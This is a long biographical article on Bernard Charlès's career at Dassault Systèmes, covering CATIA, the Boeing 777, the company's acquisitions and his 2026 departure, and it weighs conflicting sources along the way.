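# Bernard Charlès: engineer and former head of Dassault Systèmes

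## How did Bernard Charlès become head of Dassault Systèmes?

Bernard Charlès (born 1957) is a French mechanical engineer. He ran Dassault Systèmes, a French company that makes software for designing and manufacturing products, from 1995 to the end of 2023 and chaired its board until February 2026. *Bernard Charlès quitte définitivement Dassault Systèmes* (Mestayer, 2026) reported in late August that he was leaving the company for good, after Éric Trappier, the head of the Dassault group, decided to end the advisory role he had held since February.

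The company grew up around CATIA, a program for computer-aided design (CAD). Engineers use CAD software to draw a part on a screen and to calculate with its shape, for instance to plot the path of the machine that will cut it. CATIA works in three dimensions, so an engineer can turn a part round and look behind it. A digital mock-up combines every part of a product in one such model, and engineers use it in place of a full-size physical model to check that the parts fit. Charlès rose to the top during the years of CAD and the digital mock-up. Product lifecycle management (PLM) and the "virtual twin" came after he took over. PLM is software that keeps a product's designs, parts lists, changes and production plans consistent from first idea to retirement. "Virtual twin" is Dassault Systèmes' term for a model that reproduces both the shape and the behaviour of a product, a factory or a human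 organ.

### A program from an aircraft factory

CATIA began inside Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Mirage fighter and the Falcon business jet. CATIA's inventor, Francis Bernard, joined the firm as an aerodynamics engineer in 1967, according to *Francis Bernard*, a profile from CIRP, the International Academy for Production Engineering. In his memoir, *The Dassault Systemes Success Story*, he recalls that designers there still worked with pencil, paper and a drawing board.

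The skin of an aeroplane is hard to draw on paper because it curves and twists in ways that can't be unrolled onto a flat sheet. Francis Bernard's team therefore wrote programs that defined such surfaces numerically, at first to make accurate models for the wind tunnel. In 1977 Francis Bernard decided to rewrite all of this software on a single architecture with an interactive graphic display, so that people who were not computer specialists could use it. The terminals then showed only white lines, and he remembers long waits when too many people shared the same mainframe. The program was first called CATI, then CATIA, for Computer-Aided Three-dimensional Interactive Application.

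Selling it to outsiders meant offering Dassault's own design methods to other aircraft makers. Charlès (2004), in *3-D*, a talk at the École de Paris du management, told the story of how the family agreed. Marcel Dassault, the founder of the aircraft firm, admired the software but expected the venture to lose money, and let it go ahead only if its backers took a share of the risk. Charles Edelstenne, an executive of the aircraft firm, put up 10% of the capital, about two million euros by Charlès's reckoning. (Charlès was relaying this at second hand, since he was still a student in 1981.)

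Dassault Systèmes opened in September 1981 with Edelstenne as chairman and Francis Bernard as president. Twenty engineers from Bernard's team went with him, and a few stayed behind because they thought the venture too risky. The new company had almost no sales force, so IBM marketed, sold and supported CATIA worldwide under an agreement that Dassault Systèmes dates to 1981. Within months the customers included Honda, Mercedes, BMW and the American aircraft maker Grumman.

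Charlès and Francis Bernard, who both later ran the firm, disagree about how much this owed to the software. Charlès is convinced that IBM signed only to promote its computers, and says that CATIA sold poorly at first and that IBM even gave it away. Francis Bernard remembers the IBM name giving them access to customers that CATIA alone could not have reached. Both accounts can be true, and either way a firm of twenty people was reaching the world's largest manufacturers through IBM's salesmen.

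### Training and national service

Charlès studied mechanical engineering at the École normale supérieure in Cachan, now ENS Paris-Saclay, in the class of 1979. Most of the detail about these years comes from Charlès himself, through ENS Paris-Saclay Alumni's *Bernard Charlès* (2026), a profile based on an interview. According to the profile, his examiner in the oral entrance examination was the physicist Alain Aspect, who later won a Nobel Prize. Charlès did not fully understand the problem Aspect set, so he offered three readings of it, each with its own answer, and told Aspect to choose.

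He then passed the agrégation, a competitive state examination for teachers. *Bernard Charlès* (2024), Dassault Systèmes' biography of him, describes it as the most senior teaching qualification in France. He also earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering, focusing on automation and information science. In 2004 he said the doctorate was from Cachan, but a note to the alumni profile places the thesis at the Institut Supérieur des Matériaux, where he did research under André Clément, one of his Cachan professors.

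In Cachan's workshops, Charlès spent Saturdays connecting machine tools to computers so that a string of numbers would guide the cutter to make a metal part. Francis Bernard's team at Dassault worked on the same problem of turning a computer model into a metal part, but Charlès approached it from the workshop. He and a friend, Gérard Poisson, thought computers should produce shapes and motion, at a time when firms used them mostly for administration and columns of figures. Charlès wanted to start a company to do this. He later recruited Clément to Dassault Systèmes.

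National service interrupted Charlès's plans, and in 1983 the French defence procurement agency, the DGA, placed him at Dassault Systèmes as a "scientifique du contingent", a conscript who serves as an engineer or researcher. He hesitated, and credits an engineer there, Catherine Fargeon, with persuading him. In *A Long Conversation With Bernard Charles* (Deelip, 2010), an interview on a CAD blog, he says he meant to stay one year and then start his own firm. The company was 18 months old when he arrived. He put its size at thirty employees in the 2004 talk and "about ten people" in the 2026 profile. Thirty is more likely, since twenty engineers had moved to the company in 1981.

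Charlès joined Dassault Systèmes after it was founded, but the company has lately called him a co-founder. In February 2026 his successor as chairman, Pascal Daloz, paid tribute to his work "As Co-Founder and CEO" in a release from Dassault Systèmes (2026). Four months earlier, a press backgrounder from Dassault Systèmes (2025) had listed Edelstenne as "Founder and Honorary Chairman" and Charlès simply as executive chairman. Francis Bernard has a much better claim to the title, because he conceived the product, led the team out of Dassault Aviation and ran the firm from its first day. CIRP names Bernard as a co-founder, and the trade press, for instance GfxSpeak's *Isicad interview with Francis Bernard describes the early days of Dassault Systèmes*, calls him the founder. When Deelip suggested in 2010 that Charlès already had the company he once wanted to create, Charlès replied, "this is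 not my baby. I was not the one who created it." The co-founder label is therefore wrong by date, and works only as a compliment to somebody who joined while the firm was tiny and stayed for four decades.

### From conscript to head of development

Three sets of dates exist for the next twelve years, and they do not quite match.

| Step | Company biography | Charlès's own accounts | Francis Bernard's memoir |
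|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1983, as a conscript (Dassault Systèmes) | 1983; chose to stay in 1984 (Charlès) | Hired him in 1984 (Francis Bernard) |
| Technical leadership | 1986, founded a department for new technologies, research and strategy; 1988, president of strategy, research and development | Chief technical officer at 29 (ENS Paris-Saclay Alumni); from 1988, everything except sales (Deelip) | R&D manager in 1990 |
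| Head of the company | 1995 | "Officially" 1995 | 1995 |

The differing accounts of when Charlès arrived are easy to reconcile. He came as a conscript in 1983 and took a regular job in 1984, which is when Francis Bernard would remember hiring him. His first task also fits these dates. Francis Bernard had him work on CATIA's support for the IBM 5080, a colour terminal that could show surfaces and solids realistically. Shapr3D's *IBM, Lockheed and Dassault Systèmes*, a chapter of CAD history, confirms that IBM announced the terminal in late 1983.

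The claim that Charlès was chief technical officer at 29 is harder to match to a specific post. He turned 29 in March 1986, so it must refer to the department he set up that year. Neither the company's 2024 biography nor the shorter French version, *Bernard Charlès* (2021), gives him that title at any date. In 1986 he probably headed a new department with a wide brief. He took responsibility for all development in 1988, or in 1990 if Francis Bernard's recollection is more accurate.

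Some of Charlès's claims about these years are also overstated. He told Deelip that he had created the R&D department and "all the cooperation with IBM". But the IBM agreement dates from 1981, and Francis Bernard describes hiring him into an R&D department that already existed. Charlès did see a new version of the IBM partnership in 1986, and he may have had that in mind. It was meant to sell CATIA on its own merits, no longer as an extra that came with a computer.

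### The Boeing 777

In 1986 the company also won Boeing, the customer that established its reputation. Francis Bernard had failed to sell CATIA to Boeing in 1984 and 1985, when his main competitor was a program Boeing had written for itself. This time, instead of listing features, he talked to Boeing's chief executive about how to design a whole aeroplane in 3D. The chief executive agreed, and told him that IBM's involvement was the reason.

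Boeing tried the idea at full scale on the 777, a twin-engine airliner that it approved in 1990. Wolf Glende, the program's chief engineer for systems, gives the most useful description of the method in *The Boeing 777* (1997). Boeing's records of earlier aircraft showed that parts which collided or did not fit together in the factory were a major cause of design changes, and that changes cost more the later they came. Boeing replaced the usual safeguard, a physical mock-up, with what it called digital preassembly.

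In outline, an engineer started with a crude solid that did little more than reserve space for a part, placed in the coordinates of the whole aircraft. The model then went through five degrees of detail, the last of them good enough to manufacture from. Throughout, the engineer shared it with everyone working on nearby parts. Anyone could call up the parts in a given region, such as a stretch of fuselage with its frames, hydraulic lines and wiring, and check whether two solids occupied the same space. If they did, one of the parts had to move. The designer ran these checks, and a separate group called Zone Management reviewed each region independently, with five formal reviews over two years of design. Reviewers looked for clashes and checked whether a mechanic could reach and remove the parts. They used FlyThru, viewing software that came from Boeing's own computing research, not from Dassault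 Systèmes.

About 2,200 CATIA workstations were connected to eight mainframes in the Seattle area, with links to Japan, Wichita and Philadelphia. Boeing released some 90,000 sets of design data. Glende counts 4,500 engineers, in teams that also included people from manufacturing, purchasing and customer support. At the peak there were 238 such teams. Charlès's numbers are higher and have risen over time, from 6,000 engineers and a 10 billion dollar program in 2010 to 8,000 engineers in 60 countries and 15 billion dollars in the 2026 profile. In *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (IEEE Spectrum, 1995), Guy Norris put development at more than 4 billion dollars and mentioned almost 60 international *companies* as suppliers. Charlès may be counting suppliers' staff and factory spending, but Glende's count is the one to use for engineers.

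Boeing built one physical mock-up for the 777, of the nose, to find out whether digital preassembly could be trusted. The alumni profile is therefore nearly right, but not exactly, that the 777 did away with "any physical mock-up". Norris describes how engineers moved a computer-generated human figure, nicknamed Robocop, around the digital nose, then used the physical one to confirm that real crew members could move as freely.

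The digital mock-up caught many problems, though Boeing evidently had to learn how to use it. Boeing had aimed to halve changes, errors and rework. Norris reports a cut of 65%, and Glende gives reductions of 60% to 90% against the earlier 767, depending on the category. A later case study, *Boeing 777*, reports that change requests fell from 6,000 to 600. Glende writes that four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines on a typical 777 needed rework for poor fit, compared with hundreds on an aircraft designed the old way. But in Machine Design's *Boeing plans virtual everything before 7E7 rollout*, Boeing's Kevin Fowler said that about 20% of the hydraulic tubes in the first fuselage met some interference. If that aircraft also had 1,700 lines, that would be about 340 of them.

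Glende estimates that a digital dataset took about 60% more up-front effort than the equivalent 2D drawing, partly because the computers sometimes took minutes to respond. He still projected a saving of 15% to 20% on the whole program.

### Whose decision was it?

Boeing's leaders chose to drop the physical mock-ups for the 777 and use CATIA instead, according to Boeing's caption to *777 CATIA Design Team at Work* on Boeing Images. Glende also treats the method as part of Boeing's plan for the aircraft, and CATIA as the tool the program standardized on. The 2026 alumni profile, however, says that Charlès "made the bold decision" to design the 777 entirely in 3D at the age of 35. The wording is the profile writer's, but it is based on an interview with Charlès. A software supplier could not make that decision, and Charlès was 33 when Boeing approved the program in 1990.

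The strongest evidence against the 2026 version is Charlès's own 2004 talk. There he said it was Boeing that "wagered" it could develop the aeroplane without a physical prototype. He recalled that Boeing's chief executive warned him that failure would end his career early, then asked whether it was going to work, and he did not know how to answer. I see no reason to doubt this account, which fits what a nervous supplier would remember.

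Dassault Systèmes has also given Charlès more credit over time. In its 2021 biography, the company called him one of the initiators of the 777's digital mock-up, and in the 2024 version it wrote that he "initiated" it. Both versions give the year as 1995, although the aircraft had been flying since June 1994.

Charlès has also described a handwritten pledge, ten lines long in one telling and fifteen in another, in which he and the heads of Boeing and IBM committed themselves to the all-digital aircraft. Norris, in IEEE Spectrum, describes a handwritten note from 15 October 1990, but that note was signed by two Boeing executives and one from United Airlines, and it promised a reliable aircraft that passengers would like. There may well have been two notes, but the evidence for the one Charlès signed is his own account.

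The supplier's contribution is easier to establish. Charlès told Deelip that he personally gave Boeing a demonstration on a modification to the 747-400. When Boeing assembled the new hydraulics, they did not fit because the existing aircraft had departed from its design; the digital model was right. Glende does not mention Charlès but confirms that Boeing tried digital design on hydraulic tubing for the tail of the 747-400 about four years before the 777.

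By Charlès's account, the 777 commitment caused a quality crisis at Dassault Systèmes in 1988, because CATIA did not meet customers' expectations on projects that complex. His date is earlier than Boeing's formal approval of the program, so he presumably means the preparations. One weekend he telephoned the five biggest customers, invited them to audit how the company developed its software, and proposed reviewing the situation with them every month. The idea shocked his colleagues and the president, but he believes the company would not have survived without it. This account rests on his memory alone, but it is more specific than the claim about the bold decision, and it concerns something a head of development could decide.

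### The handover of 1995

Dassault Systèmes faced a second crisis in 1993 and 1994. Parametric Technology, a company near Boston, sold a program called Pro/ENGINEER in which an engineer could change one dimension and every dependent dimension would update automatically. Charlès admits that his company had not foreseen this and that Parametric took market share in every sector. Price also played a part. According to Shapr3D's history, a CATIA workstation cost over 90,000 dollars in December 1990, probably twice as much as Pro/ENGINEER on a rival machine, and needed several minutes to produce a shaded image. Charlès says Parametric won over the users while Dassault Systèmes kept the managers. He responded by expanding the company's study of competitors' products, which it had neglected.

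Charlès joined the board in 1993 and became chief executive in September 1995. Francis Bernard writes that he promoted Charlès step by step and that the handover followed an agreement with Edelstenne, the chairman. But Charlès told Deelip that he had in effect been running the company since 1988, apart from sales, and that he took the title in 1995 for French tax reasons. In that interview he describes the founder as a financier who behaved like a venture capitalist, which fits Edelstenne. He does not mention Francis Bernard, who was president throughout those years.

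Tax may explain the date, but not the choice of Charlès. The two accounts are closer than they look on that choice, because by 1995 he had been in charge of the product for at least five years, and the company's most demanding customer depended on it. Francis Bernard stayed on the executive team, opening up markets such as China, India and Russia, and retired in 2006.

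## How did he build the business from CATIA to 3DEXPERIENCE?

When Charlès took over in 1995, Dassault Systèmes depended on one family of products, built around CATIA. These products suited large manufacturers with large budgets, and IBM handled most of the sales. Over the next 28 years, he added software for other stages of a product's life, such as testing a part or planning the factory. He also took back control of sales from IBM and moved the company into medicine. By 2023, revenue had grown about 35-fold, or some 13% a year.

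| Year | Revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | FF 1.1 billion (about €170 million) | 1,672 (in 1997) |
| 2005 | about €940 million | 4,600 (in 2004) |
| 2015 | €2.84 billion | – |
| 2023 | €5.95 billion | – |
| 2025 | €6.24 billion | 25,000 |

Dassault Systèmes (1997) reported the 1995 figure in francs. The 2005 figure is a calculation. Dassault Systèmes' *Corporate Report 2005* puts revenue from PLM software, which included CATIA, at €761.8 million. The company's *Form 20-F 2005*, its annual report to the American securities regulator, gives PLM software's share of the total as 81%.

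### The 1996 listing

By the mid-1990s, some of the world's largest manufacturers relied on CATIA and wanted to know how sound its maker was. In his 2004 talk, Charlès gave this reason for going public and said large customers had helped him convince the shareholders that a listed company would be more transparent. In the 2026 alumni profile, he adds that he and Edelstenne had to persuade Serge Dassault, Marcel's son.

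Dassault Systèmes priced its shares at $23 on 28 June 1996, for trading on Nasdaq and the Paris stock exchange (Dassault Systèmes, 1996). That valued the company at about $1.2 billion. Investors applied for more than 35 times the number of shares on offer. The company received no money from the offering because existing shareholders sold all the shares in it.

Its stock market listing let Dassault Systèmes buy other firms with its own shares. Charlès found that the listing also helped him recruit the teams he wanted.

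He did not make these decisions alone. In its 1997 announcements, the company still called Edelstenne "Chairman and Chief Executive Officer" and Charlès "President", although its later biographies list Charlès as chief executive from 1995.

### SolidWorks and the smaller firms

Most small firms could not afford CATIA and the workstation it ran on, and many of their engineers still drew in two dimensions. SolidWorks, a start-up near Boston, sold a cheaper 3D program that ran on an ordinary Windows PC.

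Charlès met the SolidWorks team in 1996, when by his account it had fifteen people, was losing money and wanted to go public. He visited every month for six months to talk them out of going public. Dassault Systèmes valued the deal at about $310 million, payable in 4.85 million new shares, in *Dassault Systemes signs definitive agreement to acquire SolidWorks*, dated 24 June 1997. SolidWorks had over 3,000 customers by then, and its sales were running at about $25 million a year.

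Charlès later said he had paid forty times sales. He was counting from sales of eight million dollars, presumably the figure when he first met the team. On sales at the time of the deal, the price was about twelve times. That was still enough to raise "a few eyebrows", according to Cohen's company history, *Dassault Systèmes S.A.*

Charlès recalls that everyone predicted a loss, because SolidWorks sold at the low end of the market and through its own dealers, outside the IBM network. He kept it as a separate subsidiary with its own name, managers and more than 150 resellers. By 2005 it accounted for 19% of Dassault Systèmes' revenue, about €180 million. If the 30% operating margin Charlès quoted in 2004 still held, SolidWorks was making an operating profit of over €50 million a year.

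### From products to production

In the same years, Charlès expanded the use of CATIA well beyond aircraft. He remembers Ferdinand Piëch, the head of Volkswagen, asking why Volkswagen's engineers couldn't work the way aircraft engineers did. In its 1996 results, Dassault Systèmes announced a new contract with Renault and a larger one with Peugeot covering engines, chassis and digital mock-ups.

Charlès's next step was to sell product lifecycle management (PLM) software, which also covers work that a 3D model doesn't, such as recording the order in which a factory should assemble a car's parts and which version of a bracket the engineers have approved. The company's 2024 biography of him credits him with pioneering the concept in 1999, but this is the company's own claim.

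The company bought much of this software. ENOVIA, which dates from 1998, keeps track of parts, versions and changes so that everybody builds from the approved design. To make it, Dassault Systèmes bought IBM's Product Manager program and the laboratory that developed it, then merged the program with one of its own. In 2006 it bought MatrixOne for its customers in electronics and consumer goods (Dassault Systèmes, 2006).

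DELMIA (2000) is software for planning production. It combined three acquisitions: Deneb's robot simulation, Safework's models of the human body, and Delta's software for managing manufacturing processes. A manufacturer can use such software to check whether a robot can reach a weld, or a worker can reach a bolt, before building the production line.

SIMULIA (2005) is for testing. It came from ABAQUS, a specialist in finite element analysis that Dassault Systèmes acquired in October 2005. This method divides a part into small pieces and calculates how force or heat passes from one to the next, so an engineer can find a weak spot without breaking a prototype. Dassault Systèmes reckoned the purchase put it among the top three makers of simulation software.

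Charlès admitted in 2004 that outsiders saw no plan in his acquisitions. He said he wanted a separate brand, with its own team and sales channel, to compete against each rival, and that he cared about the people in a company perhaps even more than its technology. He also contrasted PLM with enterprise resource planning (ERP), the software firms use to manage things like orders, stock and accounts. He argued that firms had spent huge amounts on ERP just to cut costs and manage what they already had, whereas PLM would help them create new products.

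His fullest example was the Falcon 7X, a business jet from Dassault Aviation. The aircraft maker started producing parts a year later than usual and spent that year checking every function and production step on the digital model. People grew nervous about the deadline, but the first assembly took only a few weeks, which Charlès called a record. Workers could watch a film of each task on a screen, and the company removed its old production-planning software. However, Dassault Aviation was not a neutral customer, and Charlès gave no figures for the overall time or money saved.

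Toyota is a better test because it had no family tie to Dassault and took four years to persuade. By Charlès's account, it chose CATIA in March 2002 and released its first car designed with the software eighteen months later, after retraining its staff and redefining its processes.

The strategy rested on a prediction Charlès gave the same audience, that in the long run an industrial firm's value would lie mainly in its employees' know-how and its organisation. He said a factory is worth something only to whoever runs it. He compared this with money, which moves more easily now that so much of it has no physical form.

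If he was right, software that holds a firm's designs and methods matters far more than a drawing tool, and its supplier can charge more for it. His prediction was therefore also a sales argument, and he offered no figures to support it. Toyota is also an awkward example, because much of its know-how is about running factories and came from running them.

Charlès had also set the company three targets for the end of 2005: revenue of one billion (evidently euros, since he said revenue had already reached a billion dollars), an operating margin of 30%, and a million users. The company came close on the first two, with revenue of about €940 million and an operating margin of 28.6% before adjustments.

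### Buying back the customers from IBM

IBM still did much of the selling. Cohen counts some 1,500 IBM sales staff in the late 1990s, against about 200 at Dassault Systèmes. Under the original agreement, he writes, IBM kept about half of the revenue from CATIA. Charlès had worked hard to protect this arrangement. In 1992 Dassault Systèmes took over CADAM, a rival drawing program, from IBM, largely to keep the partnership exclusive. According to Cohen, IBM received a tenth of Dassault Systèmes in exchange.

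Sales through IBM made up 59% of revenue in 2003 and 52% in 2005. Dassault Systèmes warned in its 2005 filing that relying on IBM was risky, because IBM decided how much to spend on selling the software and was free to sell competing programs. Early in 2006, a competitor announced an agreement with IBM in China. Dassault Systèmes also had to wait for IBM's sales figures to calculate its own revenue.

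Dassault Systèmes took over sales of its software from IBM in stages. In 2005 it began to manage IBM's dealers in the United States and parts of Europe, and to sell through its own dealers in China, Australia and New Zealand. On 26 October 2009 it agreed to buy the rest of IBM's sales operation for about $600 million in cash (Dassault Systèmes, *Dassault Systemes and IBM Announce Intent to Integrate IBM PLM Sales Operation*, 2009). It completed the purchase on 1 April 2010 (Dassault Systèmes, 2010).

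The acquisition was odd because Dassault Systèmes was paying for contracts with customers who already used its software. Those customers could now buy directly from the firm that wrote the programs and take their complaints to it. Dassault Systèmes no longer had to share the revenue or depend on another company's priorities.

### One platform in place of many files

By 2012 Dassault Systèmes owned many programs from different makers. An earlier platform, Version 5 (1999), already connected several of them. In 2012 Charlès announced 3DEXPERIENCE, which was meant to join design, simulation and data in one place and to cover how a consumer would experience the product.

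Suppose an engineer makes a bracket in a car door two millimetres thicker. With separate programs, the engineer saves a new file and sends copies to the analyst who tests its strength, the planner who programs the robot and the buyer who orders the steel. Each of them may have to convert the file for their own program. If the planner misses the message, the robot will keep using the old shape, and perhaps nobody will notice until the bracket doesn't fit.

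A shared platform keeps one record of the bracket, and every program opens it. The engineer's change creates a new version. The analyst, the planner and the buyer can see that their work is based on the old version, and the firm can hold back production until they update their work. Nobody has to work out which file is the latest, though the analyst still has to repeat the strength test and somebody still has to approve the result.

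A platform also helps its supplier, because a customer who keeps everything in one system has a good reason to buy the next program from the same company and will find it hard to leave.

Customers also had practical reasons to hesitate. In 2005 the company had already warned investors that PLM was taking longer to sell, partly because of its complexity, and that customers needed help moving large amounts of data. Charlès acknowledged in 2004 that buyers had to reorganise their work. For example, they could no longer judge engineering teams by the number of drawings they produced. Yet when asked whether any installation had failed, he answered "Never" and conceded only that the return on investment might be disappointing, which many buyers would call a failure.

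Charlès defended 3DEXPERIENCE by pointing to clients' results. When Dassault Systèmes reported its 2015 revenue, up 13% before currency effects, he said these results were showing the platform's "significant business value". His successor, Pascal Daloz, told analysts on an earnings call in October 2025 that customers were adopting the platform more and more widely, and he reported double-digit growth in defence. Quartr's *Dassault Systèmes (DSY) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the platform's cloud revenue rose 36% that quarter.

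In November 2026, Dassault Systèmes (2026) announced that industrial customers were moving to the platform and the cloud faster. These reports all come from the company itself. They suggest real growth but also a slow start, since many customers were still making the move fourteen years after the launch.

### Into the laboratory and the clinic

Drug companies, like aircraft makers, try out many designs, and the late failures are the most expensive. Charlès made his first large purchase in this field in January 2014 with Accelrys, which sold software for modelling chemicals, biological molecules and materials, and for managing laboratory work. CIMdata's *Dassault Systèmes Acquires Accelrys* (2014), a commentary by a PLM consultancy, put the price at $750 million in cash, or 4.6 times revenue. Dassault Systèmes completed the deal on 29 April at $12.50 a share, and three weeks later made Accelrys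 the core of a new brand, BIOVIA (Dassault Systèmes, 2014).

Medidata, a much larger acquisition, sells software for clinical trials. On 12 June 2019 Dassault Systèmes (2019) agreed to pay $92.25 a share, which valued Medidata at $5.8 billion, about nine times its 2018 revenue of $636 million. When it completed the purchase that October, Dassault Systèmes (2019) expected life sciences to become its second-largest business, after transport. In February 2020 Charlès described the new direction as a shift "from things to life".

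Accelrys fits the older strategy well because a chemist can model a molecule on a screen much as an engineer models a bracket. Medidata fits less well because its software manages information about real patients, so the company has to build the connection to virtual models itself.

Medidata's slower growth became a serious problem in 2025. On 23 October, Dassault Systèmes cut its revenue forecast for the year, blaming life sciences, and its shares fell more than 15%, according to Investing.com's *Dassault Systèmes shares sink 16% after weak Q3, full-year guidance cut* (2025). Quartr specifically blames Medidata, along with an unsettled economy.

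But Medidata can't explain all of the disappointment. Licence sales fell 13% in the quarter, though the company had expected them to rise 10%. Investing.com estimated that shortfall at €50 million, roughly equal to the gap between the quarter's revenue and analysts' forecasts. Medidata sells its software by subscription, so the missing licences probably came from the older businesses.

The company responded with another acquisition. On 23 July 2026 it announced that it would buy ArisGlobal, whose AI software helps drug companies comply with regulations, for about $1.8 billion, according to Boero (2026) in *Dassault Systèmes rachète ArisGlobal pour 1,8 milliard de dollars*. While the deal was still a rumour, BFM Bourse's *La potentielle nouvelle emplette à 2 milliards de dollars de Dassault Systèmes* warned that it might annoy investors, whose shares had lost 55% in three years.

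In October the company raised its growth forecast for 2026. Boursorama's *Dassault Systèmes relève ses prévisions pour 2026* (2026) links this to a better quarter and the ArisGlobal purchase, so some of the improvement may come from acquired revenue. A month later the company announced that it had put life sciences under a single operating model with new leaders and that the business was contributing to the group's performance. It now aims for revenue above €8 billion in 2029. Charlès was no longer chairman by then, so Daloz will have to deliver on these plans.

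### How many aircraft, cars and therapies?

Charlès often describes the company's reach by what its customers make. In 2004 he said that manufacturers used its software for every aeroplane in the world and every car except those of General Motors. In the 2026 alumni profile he cites 95% of aircraft, 80% of cars and 60% of new therapies. He gives no source for either set of figures. The later figures for aircraft and cars are lower, although revenue has grown more than sixfold since 2005.

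The closest outside figures are Cohen's, which put the share in the 1990s at seven in ten new aircraft and four in ten new cars. Cohen doesn't explain how they were counted and may have taken them from the company. They support a strong lead in aircraft and a smaller share of cars in those years, but they don't confirm the percentages Charlès gives today.

Cohen also estimates that Dassault Systèmes had about 16% of the whole market for design, engineering and manufacturing software. Its software could still have been used on a much larger share of aircraft or cars, because a carmaker might design a body in CATIA and buy most of its other software elsewhere. Charlès could count that car as made with Dassault software, and perhaps also a car whose supplier used SolidWorks to design the door handles.

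The figure for therapies is the weakest of the three. Charlès says that 60% of new therapies are "designed using our software", but he is probably counting drugs whose clinical trials were managed with Medidata. Chemists design a drug before it reaches those trials.

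## Which posts and honors has he held, and what is his position now?

Charlès was due to retire from Dassault Systèmes at the end of September 2026. If he did so, he no longer holds any post there. His last job was a salaried position as "chief architect". He had resigned as executive chairman in February, after 28 years as chief executive and two more as executive chairman.

Published accounts differ on several of Charlès's dates. The best source is the annual report for 2025, which Dassault Systèmes filed with the French market regulator in March 2026. The table starts in 1993, when he was still head of strategy, research and development.

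| Dates | Charlès's post | Who else was at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 1993 – 21 February 2026 | Member of the board | – |
| September 1995 – 2002 | Chief executive "alongside" Edelstenne | Edelstenne, chairman and chief executive |
| 2002 – 8 January 2023 | Chief executive, and vice-chairman from 2016 | Edelstenne, chairman |
| 9 January – 31 December 2023 | Chairman and chief executive | Daloz, deputy chief executive |
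| 1 January 2024 – 21 February 2026 | Executive chairman | Daloz, chief executive |
| 2 March – end of September 2026 (planned) | "Chief architect", as an employee | Daloz, chairman and chief executive |

### Chief executive in 1995 or in 2002?

Charlès took the title in 1995, but Edelstenne outranked him until 2002. Both men signed the opening letter of Dassault Systèmes' *Rapport annuel 2001* (2002), Edelstenne as "Président-Directeur Général" and Charlès as "Directeur Général". Both titles can be translated as "chief executive", which explains much of the confusion. A président-directeur général chairs the board and runs the company, so Charlès was the second-ranking executive.

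In the same document, the board asked shareholders to amend the by-laws so that it could decide, by a two-thirds majority, whether to leave both jobs with one person or appoint a separate chief executive. One edit changed "un Directeur général" (a chief executive) to "le Directeur général" (the chief executive). By the third-quarter results, Dassault Systèmes (2002) was quoting Edelstenne only as chairman and Charlès as president and chief executive.

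Charlès had probably been doing most of the job already, because Edelstenne had also been running Dassault Aviation since 2000 and can't have had much time to manage a second company day to day.

Charlès was first appointed to the board on 8 April 1993, the same day as Edelstenne, although some accounts say he joined in 1996, the year of the stock market listing.

He became chairman in January 2023, although some accounts wrongly give the year as 2022. Dassault Systèmes (2022) announced the plan in April 2022, with Edelstenne remaining chairman until the following January. Dassault Systèmes (2023) confirmed the change on 9 January 2023, Edelstenne's 85th birthday.

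The by-laws proposed in 2002 also barred anyone over 65 from serving as chief executive. Charlès was 66 when he handed over the job, so the company must have relaxed that rule.

### What an executive chairman does

A French board of directors sets a company's broad direction and supervises the people who run it. The chairman organises the board's work and reports on it to shareholders. The chief executive runs the business and can sign contracts on the company's behalf, within limits. At Dassault Systèmes, for instance, he needs the board's approval for any acquisition above €750 million. The board can dismiss him at any time.

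When one person is both chairman and chief executive, the head of the business also leads the board that supervises it. Dassault Systèmes acknowledged the problem in March 2022, before Charlès combined the two posts, by naming Laurence Daures, a finance professor, as lead independent director. She can convene the independent directors before a major decision and deals with conflicts of interest.

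As executive chairman from January 2024, Charlès led the board and also worked on long-term matters that Daloz proposed to him: strategy, fundamental research, and relations with governments and certain customers. Daloz had to keep him informed of important decisions but now held the legal power to run the company.

### The handover to Daloz

Pascal Daloz began as a consultant on technology and innovation at Arthur D. Little, then analysed technology companies for the bank Crédit Suisse First Boston. He joined Dassault Systèmes in 2001 and spent most of the next two decades in strategy and marketing. He became chief financial officer in 2018, took charge of operations in 2020 and became deputy chief executive in 2023.

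The board made Charlès vice-chairman in 2016 so that he could replace Edelstenne at short notice. Daloz spent a year as Charlès's deputy before becoming chief executive on 1 January 2024. He also replaced Charlès as chairman of Centric Software, a subsidiary, on 31 October 2025.

On Saturday 21 February 2026, Dassault Systèmes announced that Charlès was stepping down as chairman and leaving the board "for personal reasons", with immediate effect. The board unanimously appointed Daloz chairman, and he remained chief executive. The company scheduled a call with investors for 8 a.m. on Monday.

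Charlès said he had asked to be released from his duties and that Daloz had his full confidence. He described himself as "at heart, a product and technology leader" and offered to help bring customers to the company's new AI products. He didn't explain the personal reasons.

A month later, the company described the change in its annual report as the final step of a succession plan prepared years earlier. Both explanations can be true, since Charlès's request may have determined only when the successor chosen under the plan would take over.

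The company's shares ended 2025 at €23.84, down 29% in twelve months, after a fall of 24% in 2024. Revenue still grew by 4% before currency effects, and the operating margin reached 32% on the company's adjusted figures. The board awarded Daloz only 40% of the target amount for the part of his 2025 bonus tied to competitive position, which depends partly on how fast rivals grow. Neither Charlès nor the company connected his resignation with any of this.

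### From chief architect to retirement

Charlès returned as an employee nine days after he resigned. According to Mestayer in the French business publication l'Informé, he worked on research and development and advised Daloz, who wanted to keep him close. In March the company was still telling shareholders that he was "fully engaged" in supporting its new products.

On 28 August Mestayer reported that Charlès would leave all his roles at the end of September and retire. A company spokeswoman confirmed this.

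The reason for his departure is less certain. Mestayer reports, citing the publication's own information, that Éric Trappier made the decision with the Dassault family's agreement. Mestayer also quotes an unnamed person close to the family, who called it a "fausse bonne idée" (an idea that only looks good) for the new boss to keep the old chairman beside him as an employee.

Trappier was in a position to insist. He chairs Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, the family's holding company, and the family has almost 40% of Dassault Systèmes' shares and 53% of the votes. In March 2026 the Dassault Systèmes board had proposed him as a director. The chief architect's job was short-lived, which suggests that somebody changed the plan. But the confirmed facts would also fit Charlès deciding to retire at 69, and the claim that Trappier played a part comes from unnamed sources.

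### Pay

Charlès was the best-paid company head in France in 2017, with a package worth €24.6 million. The figure comes from Proxinvest, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, and was reported in The Connexion's article *Study*. The average for heads of companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index, was €5.1 million.

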